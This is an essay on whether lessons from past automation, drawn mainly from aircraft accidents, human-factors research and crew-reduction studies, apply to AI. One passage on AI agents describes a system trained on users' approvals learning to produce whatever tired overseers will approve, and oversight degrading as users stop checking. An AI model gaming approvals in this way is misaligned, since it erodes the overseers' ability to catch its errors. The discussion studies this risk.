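# Does the history of automation tell us what AI will do?

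## The dispute over what past automation shows about AI

Automation means giving machines work that people did before. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have automated much of the work in chemical plants, power stations, aircraft and factories. Researchers in human factors, a field that developed over the same period, study how automation affects the people doing the work. They treat the people and machines that do a job together as one unit, a *human-machine system*, because changing the machine changes what the people have to do. Over the decades, they have described effects that they say recur with each new kind of machine.

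People disagree about whether artificial intelligence will have these effects too. On the *continuity view*, AI will follow the patterns of earlier automation. It will change human work without removing it, and it will fail in situations that its designers did not foresee. On the *break view*, AI differs enough from earlier automation that those patterns will not hold. A hospital that plans for continuity, for example, will keep its specialists in practice and pay for their training, while one that plans for a break may stop hiring them. Few people hold either view without qualification. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a long-standing advocate of continuity, has listed what he thinks is new about recent machines, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued on both sides within a few weeks.

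### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the continuity view goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on industrial control rooms, with some examples from the flight deck. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that investigators had found operator errors behind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators to eliminate human error. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that removing operators could make matters worse.

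Her argument starts with designers, who regard the operator as unreliable and automate every task they can specify. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people do them well, or gave much thought to supporting them. They make up the *residual human role*, the work that people still do after automation, such as supervision, repair and handling the unexpected. In a control room, this role consists of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

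Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer gets to practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may act like a novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over within seconds has no such chance. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary day.

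Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because it decides faster and weighs more variables than they can, which is why the company installed it. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". Later researchers use the term *out-of-the-loop problem* for the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a machine do what they used to do.

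The remedies she considers are partial: a short period of manual control in each shift, automatic shutdown where it is inexpensive, and simulator practice, which cannot reproduce unknown faults. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in human training.

This is mostly reasoning from psychology, supported by small studies with mixed results. In one pair of experiments she reports, people did better by hand when they had a single control loop to manage, and better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her case is therefore compatible with automation that improves results overall. Her points about fading skill and limited attention are about people, so they hold whatever sort of machine is being watched. Her statement that there "will always be a substantial human involvement" depends on costs and public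 opinion, because she argues that some operations are not worth automating and that the public will not accept high-risk systems without a person in them. Costs fall and opinions shift, so "always" is much less secure than the rest of her argument.

### From ironies to laws

Woods (2002) tried to generalize such findings in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. He attributed most failed projects to what he called the *substitution myth*, the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The belief can be traced to the psychologist Paul Fitts. In 1951, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) recount in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Fitts proposed going through the functions of a system one by one and asking whether a human or a machine should perform each. Woods objects that handing a task to a machine changes the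 work. People have to set up, watch and coordinate the new machine, and they adapt their habits to it. Their adaptations hide the trouble from designers, who then blame the remaining failures on human error.

His best-known generalisation is the *law of stretched systems*. On this account, every system runs at its capacity and people exploit any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity", so labour-saving equipment produces more work at a higher pace. Woods first quotes a finding from a history of the 1991 Gulf War that commanders used equipment meant to ease the burden on its operators to demand more from them. He edited out the military terms and remarked that the quotation could have come from a study of hospitals or air traffic control. The example illustrates the law well, but a researcher who looks for stretched systems will find them, and the example doesn't show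 how often the opposite happened.

In 2005 Woods and Robert Hoffman, a psychologist at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, went further and argued that nine "principles" of human-centred computing were scientific laws. Hoffman and various colleagues had proposed the principles in a series of essays for engineers. Woods and Hoffman thought it was true, but too weak, to call them mnemonics, cautionary tales, design guidelines or empirical generalisations. They chose "laws" because the statements concern whole classes of things, rest on observation and reach beyond the cases observed so far. One example was the law of stretched systems. Someone overwhelmed by email may wish for good voice recognition, they wrote, but the correspondents would have it too, the pace would rise, and everyone would be as overloaded as before.

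Hoffman and Woods admit that engineers break these laws every day, whereas nothing travels faster than light. They reply that no one can build a *good* human-centred system that violates the laws. If "good" means that the system supports people in the way the laws describe, the claim is true by definition, and no accident record or production figure could count against it. If "good" is measured independently, for example by deaths per million flights or cost per unit, a single system that violates the laws and does well would refute the claim. Hoffman and Woods also suggested testing whether following some of the laws forces engineers to break others. That could show that the laws contradict each other, but not that they are true of real systems.

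Woods's own 2002 formulation is easier to check. He wrote that developers may treat the laws as optional, but those who break them will miss their own performance goals. Companies often announce their goals, and one can look up whether they met them. The law of stretched systems has another weakness. It has no time limit, so a defender can always say that a workplace with slack has not been stretched yet.

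Hoffman and Woods, with the psychologist Paul Feltovich, had also warned of a "reductive tendency" to assume that a design principle has the same effects across different and changing work contexts. Applying a law drawn from cockpits to language models without checking whether it holds there would be a clear example.

### "A little more technology"

Woods later used this history to criticize developers. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, a talk about 35 years of "picking up the pieces", Woods (2015) placed waves of technology on a timeline from industrial automation through expert systems and cockpit computers to machine learning and drones. He wrote the same promise, which he dated to 1984, along the whole timeline: "A little more technology will be enough, this time". The timeline also shows *automation surprises* throughout, events in which an automated system does something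 that its operators did not expect and cannot at first explain. Woods lists what operators ask at such moments ("What's it doing?", "How do I stop it from doing that?") beside what developers answer ("System performed as designed", "Our next version will be better").

The charge is good evidence that developers tend to be too optimistic. It is weaker evidence about any particular machine, because a promise that failed in 1984, 1995 and 2010 can still come true once the technology has improved enough. Predicting from the earlier waves also assumes that AI belongs in the same *reference class*, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. When Woods asked what was different about the latest wave, he answered "scale, reach, adaptiveness", meaning that machines act in more places, at a greater distance from the people responsible, and adjust their behaviour as they go. He concluded that coordination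 between people and machines would matter more.

Two years earlier Woods had helped to write a catalogue of the beliefs that he blames for the repetition. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, reject these ideas:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. A ladder of "levels of autonomy" is a sound scientific basis for planning its development.
3. Autonomy is a component that one can install.
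4. Autonomous systems are in fact autonomous.
5. Full autonomy, once achieved, ends the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The objection to ladders concerns the *degree of automation*, a term researchers still use for how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. Bradshaw and his co-authors, following a 2012 report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, point out that a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labour, so a single number for the whole can mislead. They also use the example of a thermostat to argue that no system is simply autonomous. A thermostat can control a house's temperature without help but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Every machine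 is competent only within a certain range of conditions and may fail badly outside it.

They do allow exceptions, such as some industrial manufacturing jobs where it makes sense to minimise human involvement. They also predicted that "for the foreseeable future" even the brightest machines would be limited in the generality of their reasoning. That forecast has held up poorly, since general-purpose language models now write, program, plan and analyse across most fields of office work. One premise of the 2013 case for human-machine teamwork is therefore much weaker, but the premises about human attention and skill are not.

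### Five claims to test

People commonly expect five regularities from this literature and the economics of technology to hold for AI. Most of them came from psychologists and engineers. Others also argue that adoption is slow, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the dispute over AI and work describes two camps. The "patient" camp expects brittle models, invented facts and the labour of reorganising companies to hold back adoption. The "alarmed" camp fears that advanced systems will replace tasks from end to end and that companies built around AI will push their rivals into layoffs.

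| Claimed regularity | Main ground for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work changes when a machine takes over a task | Woods on the substitution myth | The surrounding work stays as it was |
| A human role remains | Bainbridge on leftover tasks, costs and public acceptance | An organisation runs the whole job for years with no one supervising, repairing or on call |
| People monitor poorly and lose skill | Bainbridge on vigilance and practice | Professionals who mostly watch take over as well as those who work by hand |
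| Machines fail outside their design conditions | Bradshaw and colleagues on the limits of competence | A machine does as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones |
| Adoption and job loss are slow | The patient camp on brittleness and reorganisation | Employment in an occupation collapses within a few years of a capable machine's arrival |

One of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. For example, a machine might work far outside the conditions its makers had in mind and still take twenty years to spread. But poor monitoring is a problem only if people still monitor the machine, so that claim depends on the claim that a human role remains. The claim about the human role also has the boldest advocates, including the historian David Mindell, who defends it with forty years of examples from robots in extreme environments.

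### What "different" can mean

People who say that this time is different may mean that AI can do things no earlier machine could, that the human role will disappear, or that change will come faster than before. They often switch between these claims, but evidence for the first does not necessarily support the other two.

In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that if the exponential progress of recent years continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. This claim about capability does not directly imply anything about the human role. Bainbridge's opening irony was that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial.

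Amodei has wavered on the human role. Fortune (May 2026) reports that he appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest component limits the speed of the whole. If a machine does a share *p* of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. With *p* at 90%, that is ten times. Amodei said roughly that everyone does the remaining 10%, which grows to fill the working day and makes people ten times as productive. In June, according to Fortune (July 2026), he argued that significant and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both positions are consistent with the formula. As *p* rises from 90% to 99%, the remaining human work becomes more valuable because each hour of it yields more output, but at 100% there is no human work left. The positions differ on whether *p* will reach 100%,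 and a record of jobs that machines did only in part provides little evidence about that.

The newest evidence concerns the speed of AI development. A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's staff tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative.

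Cotra (2026) draws the boldest inference, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the work on still better ones, what she calls a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. An estimate with a lower end of 1.1 cannot support much extrapolation, but its central value, a doubling driven largely by AI, is still a striking departure from earlier automation, since no autopilot helped to design its successor on this scale. The figures describe progress inside a laboratory and are weak evidence of how soon an airline or a hospital will change the way it works.

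### The case for a break, and the reply

Help with AI research is one of three strong reasons to think AI will break with the pattern of past automation. The other two challenge the mechanisms behind the older findings. The first of these is that modern systems learn their behaviour from data. In Bainbridge's account, people keep the tasks that a designer cannot work out how to automate. But given enough examples or a way to score its attempts, a learning system can acquire abilities that its makers could not have written down, and those tasks are then no longer safe from automation.

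The other reason is AI's generality. An autopilot only flies aircraft, so workers displaced by one machine could move into related occupations. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describes Amodei's argument that AI removes this option. If finance shrinks, people can move into consulting, law or management, but a general substitute for mental work would compete for all of those jobs at once, and for the new ones that would otherwise appear. The argument is sound if AI reaches related occupations at about the same time. Where regulation, physical work or customers who want a person prevent that, displaced workers can still change occupations.

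The fullest reply from human factors is that of Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. Bainbridge's warnings still apply, she argues, and learning systems add five ironies of their own:

- AI is still not that intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people are able to understand it.
- The more capable it is, the less well people compensate for its shortcomings.
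- The more intelligent it is, the harder its limits and biases are to see.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

The first item dates from spring 2023, when Endsley could describe ChatGPT as able only to rephrase stored information and predict the next word. That description no longer fits current systems. The other four problems get worse as AI improves, so they are a more serious answer to the break view than any list of things AI cannot do.

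Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, agree that present systems learn from data, adapt to their users and transfer from one task to another. They argue that such systems "extend, but do not invalidate" decades of automation research. In their example, a neural network controls a heating system, and the residents find it harder to tell when the heater will come on, which is a stronger form of an old problem. They present their model as a conceptual framework that still needs validation, so their case for continuity rests on reasoning rather than new data.

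Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own and ask a user to approve some of them. They argue that users tire of approving steps and stop checking them, and that their skill at the underlying task declines, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reject the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate while an agent acts, and because agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Both replies rely on differences between agents and earlier technology, but they are consistent with the conclusion that an old problem will continue, since faster change can make it worse. The paper also describes a possible effect that Bainbridge's plants did not have. If developers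 train a system on its users' approvals, careless approvals teach it to produce whatever tired users will approve.

All these replies depend on a person still overseeing the machine. Endsley says the old problems remain "as long as people need to interact with" the AI and correct its deficiencies. A defender of the break view can accept every finding about vigilance and skill and conclude that the answer is to remove the human. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that this relies on future advances in reliability that no one has demonstrated. Studies of tired operators cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how reliable machines will become.

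### The kinds of evidence

Accident reports are the most detailed source on how people and automation fail together, because investigators reconstruct events minute by minute. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand and work with their automation. But no one writes a comparable report when automation prevents an accident, so this count cannot show whether automation made flying more or less safe.

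In a laboratory, researchers can change the machine and hold everything else constant. Strauch describes an early experiment in which Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand noticed its failures better than people who watched an automatic controller. The usual weakness of such experiments is that the tasks are simple, so results from volunteers at a screen may not hold for trained staff. Whether they do is still an open question for the *lumberjack effect*, the claim that more automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when the automation fails.

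*Field evidence*, meaning data from real work or from professionals at realistic tasks, avoids that weakness, but a fair comparison is hard to keep. Once a tool is used widely enough to matter, there may be hardly anyone left to compare its users with. In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools sped them up. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the follow-up broke down because developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they would not join a control group without it.

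Economic series, such as employment and output by occupation, cover whole countries and do not depend on volunteers, but they lag behind events because reorganising firms and compiling statistics both take time. In July 2026, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, drawing on 18 months of the company's research, said he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, according to Fortune. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, which is consistent with either slow adoption or a rapid change that had only just begun.

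## Airliner cockpits: fewer crashes and new kinds of failure

Aviation supplies more of the continuity view's examples than any other industry, and its accident statistics are unusually good. Airliners had autopilots before the jet age, but researchers focused on the changes of the early 1980s, when manufacturers replaced most cockpit dials with screens and added the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. Many of the new aircraft needed a crew of two instead of three, because computers now monitored the engines and fuel, which had been the flight engineer's job. If Bainbridge was right, the remaining pilots would monitor the machines poorly and fly worse when they had to take over. Some did, and a few crashed aircraft in which nothing had broken, but flying became many times safer over the same decades.

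### Mode confusion

In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, human-factors researchers working with NASA, published a list of open questions about flight-deck automation (reprinted in Gawron, 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). They asked how quickly manual skills deteriorate, and whether an automated system should make a change and then inform the pilot or wait until the pilot has acknowledged it. Designers of the new cockpits often had the computer make the change before informing the pilot.

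Many of these were changes of *mode*, a setting that determines what the system does with a given instruction. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five methods just for changing altitude. Pilots had to know how each one worked and remember which was active. Losing track, called *mode confusion*, often led to an automation surprise. Sarter and Woods added "how in the world did we get into that mode?" to Wiener's list of the questions heard most often on such a flight deck.

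Sometimes pilots picked the wrong mode themselves. On the A320, they entered the rate of descent and the angle of descent in the same window, and the two looked almost alike. Gawron lists a crew approaching San Diego in June 1990 who set 3,000 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.0 degrees, went far too low and caught the error. In January 1992 another A320 crew, near Strasbourg, apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. The plane hit a mountain and 87 people died.

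In other cases the mode changed although no pilot had asked for it. Sarter and Woods trace one such *indirect mode change* in the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore in February 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had entered as a target, and the automation switched to a mode for levelling off there.
2. A pilot entered a lower altitude. Normally a pilot also had to pull a knob to start such a descent. In the levelling-off mode, entering the number was enough to activate a mode called "open descent".
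3. In open descent the engines go to idle, the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and it ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route.
4. With no power, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending steeply.
5. The crew noticed 10 seconds before impact, too late for idling engines to recover.

The crash killed 92 people. The automation had worked as programmed throughout, and a pilot who expected no mode change had little reason to check the mode display. Gawron's table lists the cause as "Inappropriate use of open descent mode", which is accurate but doesn't explain how the crew got into that mode.

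Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots in a simulator to test how well they understood these systems. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust. Only four of the 20 managed the automation correctly, and one of those four was just following standard procedure. Fourteen had at least one wrong idea of how to switch off the automatic approach. About half did not understand what the system would do after losing the radio signal that guides the descent.

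This is field evidence, but the researchers designed the flight to probe weak spots, so it shows that gaps in knowledge were common but gives little indication of how often they mattered on ordinary flights. Experienced pilots were better at choosing among the modes, so part of the problem was inexperience. Lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6% of the confidential incident reports that a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team analysed in 1996. The team warned that this figure could be too low, because people can hardly report something they were unaware of.

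### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is the best-known example of pilots failing to take over from automation. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the crash from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the Atlantic floor two years later.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet at night on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left for a scheduled rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. Without reliable readings, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

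The correct response was to hold a known nose angle and power setting until the speed readings returned. Instead the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling and the pilot was still mostly pulling back.

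The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computer rejected the data it needed to detect a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, and all 228 people on board died.

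The sequence closely matches Bainbridge's account. The automation disengaged suddenly, in an abnormal situation, leaving control to people who rarely flew by hand at that height. The accident is weaker evidence that automation had eroded their skill. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude, so they may have lacked the skill from the start. Earlier crews flying the same family of aircraft had safely handled the loss of their speed readings in cruise.

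### The 737 MAX

The automation on flight 447 stopped when its data became unreliable, but on the Boeing 737 MAX it kept operating. Boeing had fitted this version of the 737 with larger engines, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, engineers added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too large. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft.

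If the sensor falsely reported a high angle, MCAS forced the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted for up to 10 seconds, paused for five, and started again for as long as the false reading continued. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) calculates that for each nose-up command from the pilot, MCAS could command twice that amount in the opposite direction.

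On 29 October 2018 this happened to Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS by name, so the pilots did not know the system existed. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The evening before, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

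Boeing then told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut electric power to the stabiliser as instructed and tried to move it with a hand-operated wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser kept them from turning the wheel. They restored the power to use the electric controls, which also reactivated MCAS. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

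Dekker and Woods see these crashes as one instance of a general risk. They draw on an old warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about literal-minded machines, which cannot check whether their model of the world matches the real one. MCAS made the correction needed when an aircraft's nose is too high, but the nose was not too high. Dekker and Woods call such automation "wrong, strong and silent", strong because it has the authority to act by itself and silent because it gives people little indication of what it is doing. They expect such failures wherever organisations give machines high authority in a changing environment, and they include the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost a fortune in 2012 because of its own software.

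Many engineers would say that MCAS was simply a bad design. Checking a second sensor, which is standard practice for a system this powerful, could have revealed that the two disagreed. Dekker and Woods reply that this treats each case as a one-off, and that some other sensor or hidden link in the software will cause the next. They want developers to list misbehaving automation as a top-level failure in every risk analysis. They also blame Boeing, which had kept MCAS out of its safety case and whose alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on 80% of the fleet.

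They argue convincingly that no machine senses everything, so some mismatch between its model and the world will always be possible. To show that the risk is "out of control", they would need a failure rate, but they give examples instead. Boeing's repair is also some evidence against that claim. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and the 737 MAX had no further fatal crashes through the end of 2025. Better machines might reduce the problem more generally by checking each sensor against all their other data, but that would not make them any easier to overrule when they are wrong.

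### Accident rates by generation

Manufacturers publish yearly statistics that let readers compare more and less automated aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built passenger and cargo jets into four generations by cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | New cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
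| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Screens, flight management systems, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot can command | 0.04 |

The rates are ten-year averages. For generations 3 and 4, the ten years end in 2025. For generations 1 and 2, they end around 1981 and 2008, when those jets last flew in large numbers. Generation 4 made about 21 million flights in 2025. That many flights would lead to about one fatal accident at generation 4's rate, three at generation 3's and 23 at generation 2's last rate.

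Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison because its aircraft made 79% of the generation 4 flights. Two of its choices also favour generation 4. It counts the 737 MAX as generation 3, and it leaves out the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. These choices don't explain the gap, since counting the two MAX crashes and the 787 crash under generation 4 would raise its rate only to roughly 0.06, against 0.13 for generation 3.

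It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to automation. Airbus itself attributes part of it to regulation, training and safety culture. Aircraft with modern cockpits are also newer and often have different operators. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents for 2025, involving aircraft 20, 32 and 34 years old. One collided with an army helicopter and another lost an engine on take-off, and a more modern cockpit might not have saved either.

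The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence. Generation 3 brought terrain warnings, and the rate at which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from the generation before. Generation 4 brought *flight envelope protection*, software that refuses commands which would stall or overstress the aircraft, and fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91%. General improvements in airlines or training would probably not have matched the purpose of each device so closely. Envelope protection can override the crew, whereas terrain warnings only inform them, so automation with a great deal of authority has probably saved many lives. The MAX accident reports alone would not show this.

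The MAX is still an exception to the trend. Boeing's figures put its rate of fatal hull losses (fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft) at 0.27 per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 series and 0.04 for Airbus' competing A320neo family. The MAX figure is imprecise because it is based on only two crashes, but both were due to the same badly designed function, which was part of the automation added to the MAX.

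### What a file of accidents leaves out

Endsley's count of 26 automation-related accidents, mentioned earlier, comes from Gawron's table, which includes incidents as well as accidents. In several cases, including the one at San Diego, the crew recovered and nobody was hurt. Most of the entries come from examples that the FAA team compiled in 1996 to illustrate human-factors problems on the flight deck. Only two are later than 1996, and Air France 447 is missing. Some have little to do with automation. One involved a turboprop that met severe icing, and another involved a Boeing 737 whose pilots were late in using reverse thrust on a runway in Chicago.

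Such a collection helps show how people and automation fail together. But Gawron's table includes only accidents that automation caused, and to work out automation's net effect we would also need to know how many it prevented. The table also doesn't give the number of flights, which matters because 26 cases in 41 years would be alarming for a small airline but very few for an industry that now makes 35 million flights a year.

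A rising share of automation-related accidents can mislead in the same way. According to Insurance Journal (2018), automation-related crashes make up a growing share of the few that still occur. Suppose that an industry has 100 crashes a decade, ten of them related to automation, and that new equipment prevents 80 of the other 90. The automation-related share rises from 10% to 50%, although the number of automation-related crashes has not changed. Steve Wallace, a former chief accident investigator at the FAA, told the same outlet that automation has been "a tremendous boon to safety" and also a factor in many accidents. The lumberjack effect would lead us to expect both the safety gain and the accidents.

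Statistical studies of accident databases have not settled whether automation contributes to accidents. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) used US records from 1983 to 1999 and found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to total accidents, but automation problems did not. With so few years of data, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of automation.

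### Do pilots forget how to fly?

Wiener and Curry's question about skills got a fairly direct answer 34 years later, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). For that paper, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and abnormal situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

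The pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

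This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual control to suffer too. It fits Air France 447 better, since the crew's first problem there was understanding their instrument readings. Sixteen pilots is a small group, though, and the researchers did not test them earlier in their careers, so they could only infer how much skill the pilots had lost. The link between wandering minds and weaker skills is a correlation, and pilots who are less engaged in general might show both.

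Automation can also free attention for other things. Gawron describes a 1976 experiment in which seven pilots flew approaches in a 737 simulator. They spent 73% of the time looking at one central instrument, the flight director, when they flew by hand. This fell to 50% with the autopilot on, and they looked at more of the other instruments. Whether professionals keep their skills may depend on the skill and on what they do with the time they gain. The same question comes up again with doctors who read scans alongside AI.

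### Flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly a large airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this *extended minimum-crew operations*, and a possible later step is a single pilot for the whole flight. The manufacturers have a respectable historical argument. Airliners once carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and airlines removed all three as equipment improved, while accident rates kept falling. Opponents of the two-person crew had warned it would be dangerous, and a US presidential task force rejected their case in 1981.

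The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to test whether one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

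Much of their reasoning concerns work that pilots do for each other without being assigned it. In one simulation study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague in the next seat was ill. They can pick up odd inputs, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask what is wrong. The cameras and heart monitors that the researchers examined were slower and less accurate. Two pilots also constantly check each other's actions, and the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for that. Toilet breaks were another difficulty, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the experiments assumed that one pilot would fly alone for two and a half. These examples illustrate Woods's point that handing over a task changes the work around it.

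Waking the other pilot is not a quick remedy. Earlier studies suggest that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The project's own experiment found no effect on performance, but it had few participants, and crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. In another experiment, most pilots had trouble following a rule to wait out a recovery period before helping, and some called a fixed wait unrealistic in an emergency. The whole emergency on Air France 447 lasted under four and a half minutes. That flight crashed with two pilots at the controls throughout, so having a second pilot does not guarantee a safe outcome. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, according to press reports, a third pilot who was riding along off duty suggested cutting the power.

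The finding is about what the manufacturers could prove, and does not show that one pilot would be unsafe. The researchers say repeatedly that the companies had not given details of the systems they were developing, so no one could assess them. EASA limited its conclusion to "current cockpit design" and left open that a future "Smart Cockpit" might change the answer. The agency had already signalled that cockpits would have to change first (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). It had also moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

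The pilots' federation IFALPA went further than the evidence when it argued, in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency, that automation "cannot compensate" for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The transport workers' federation ITF has joined the campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Their members' jobs are at stake, just as the manufacturers' sales are. Rutten and colleagues expected removing a pilot to have little economic effect unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

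Regulators have so far moved cautiously in 2026. In September the FAA withdrew an authorisation that let some Cessna Citation business jets fly with one pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the agency's head supported exploring another way to allow these flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). These are small jets, so the dispute is only weak evidence of what automation could do in an airliner, but it does suggest that a safety case should not depend on everyone following the conditions.

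Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is preparing specific requirements for AI in aviation, and that developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne in September. EASA wants new cockpit technology to be proven beneficial on flights with two pilots before the agency considers removing one. This is slow, but it could produce evidence that accident files lack. If airlines record every time a system catches something both pilots missed, every false alarm, and every error that only the second pilot caught, EASA will be able to compare the system with the pilot it is meant to replace.

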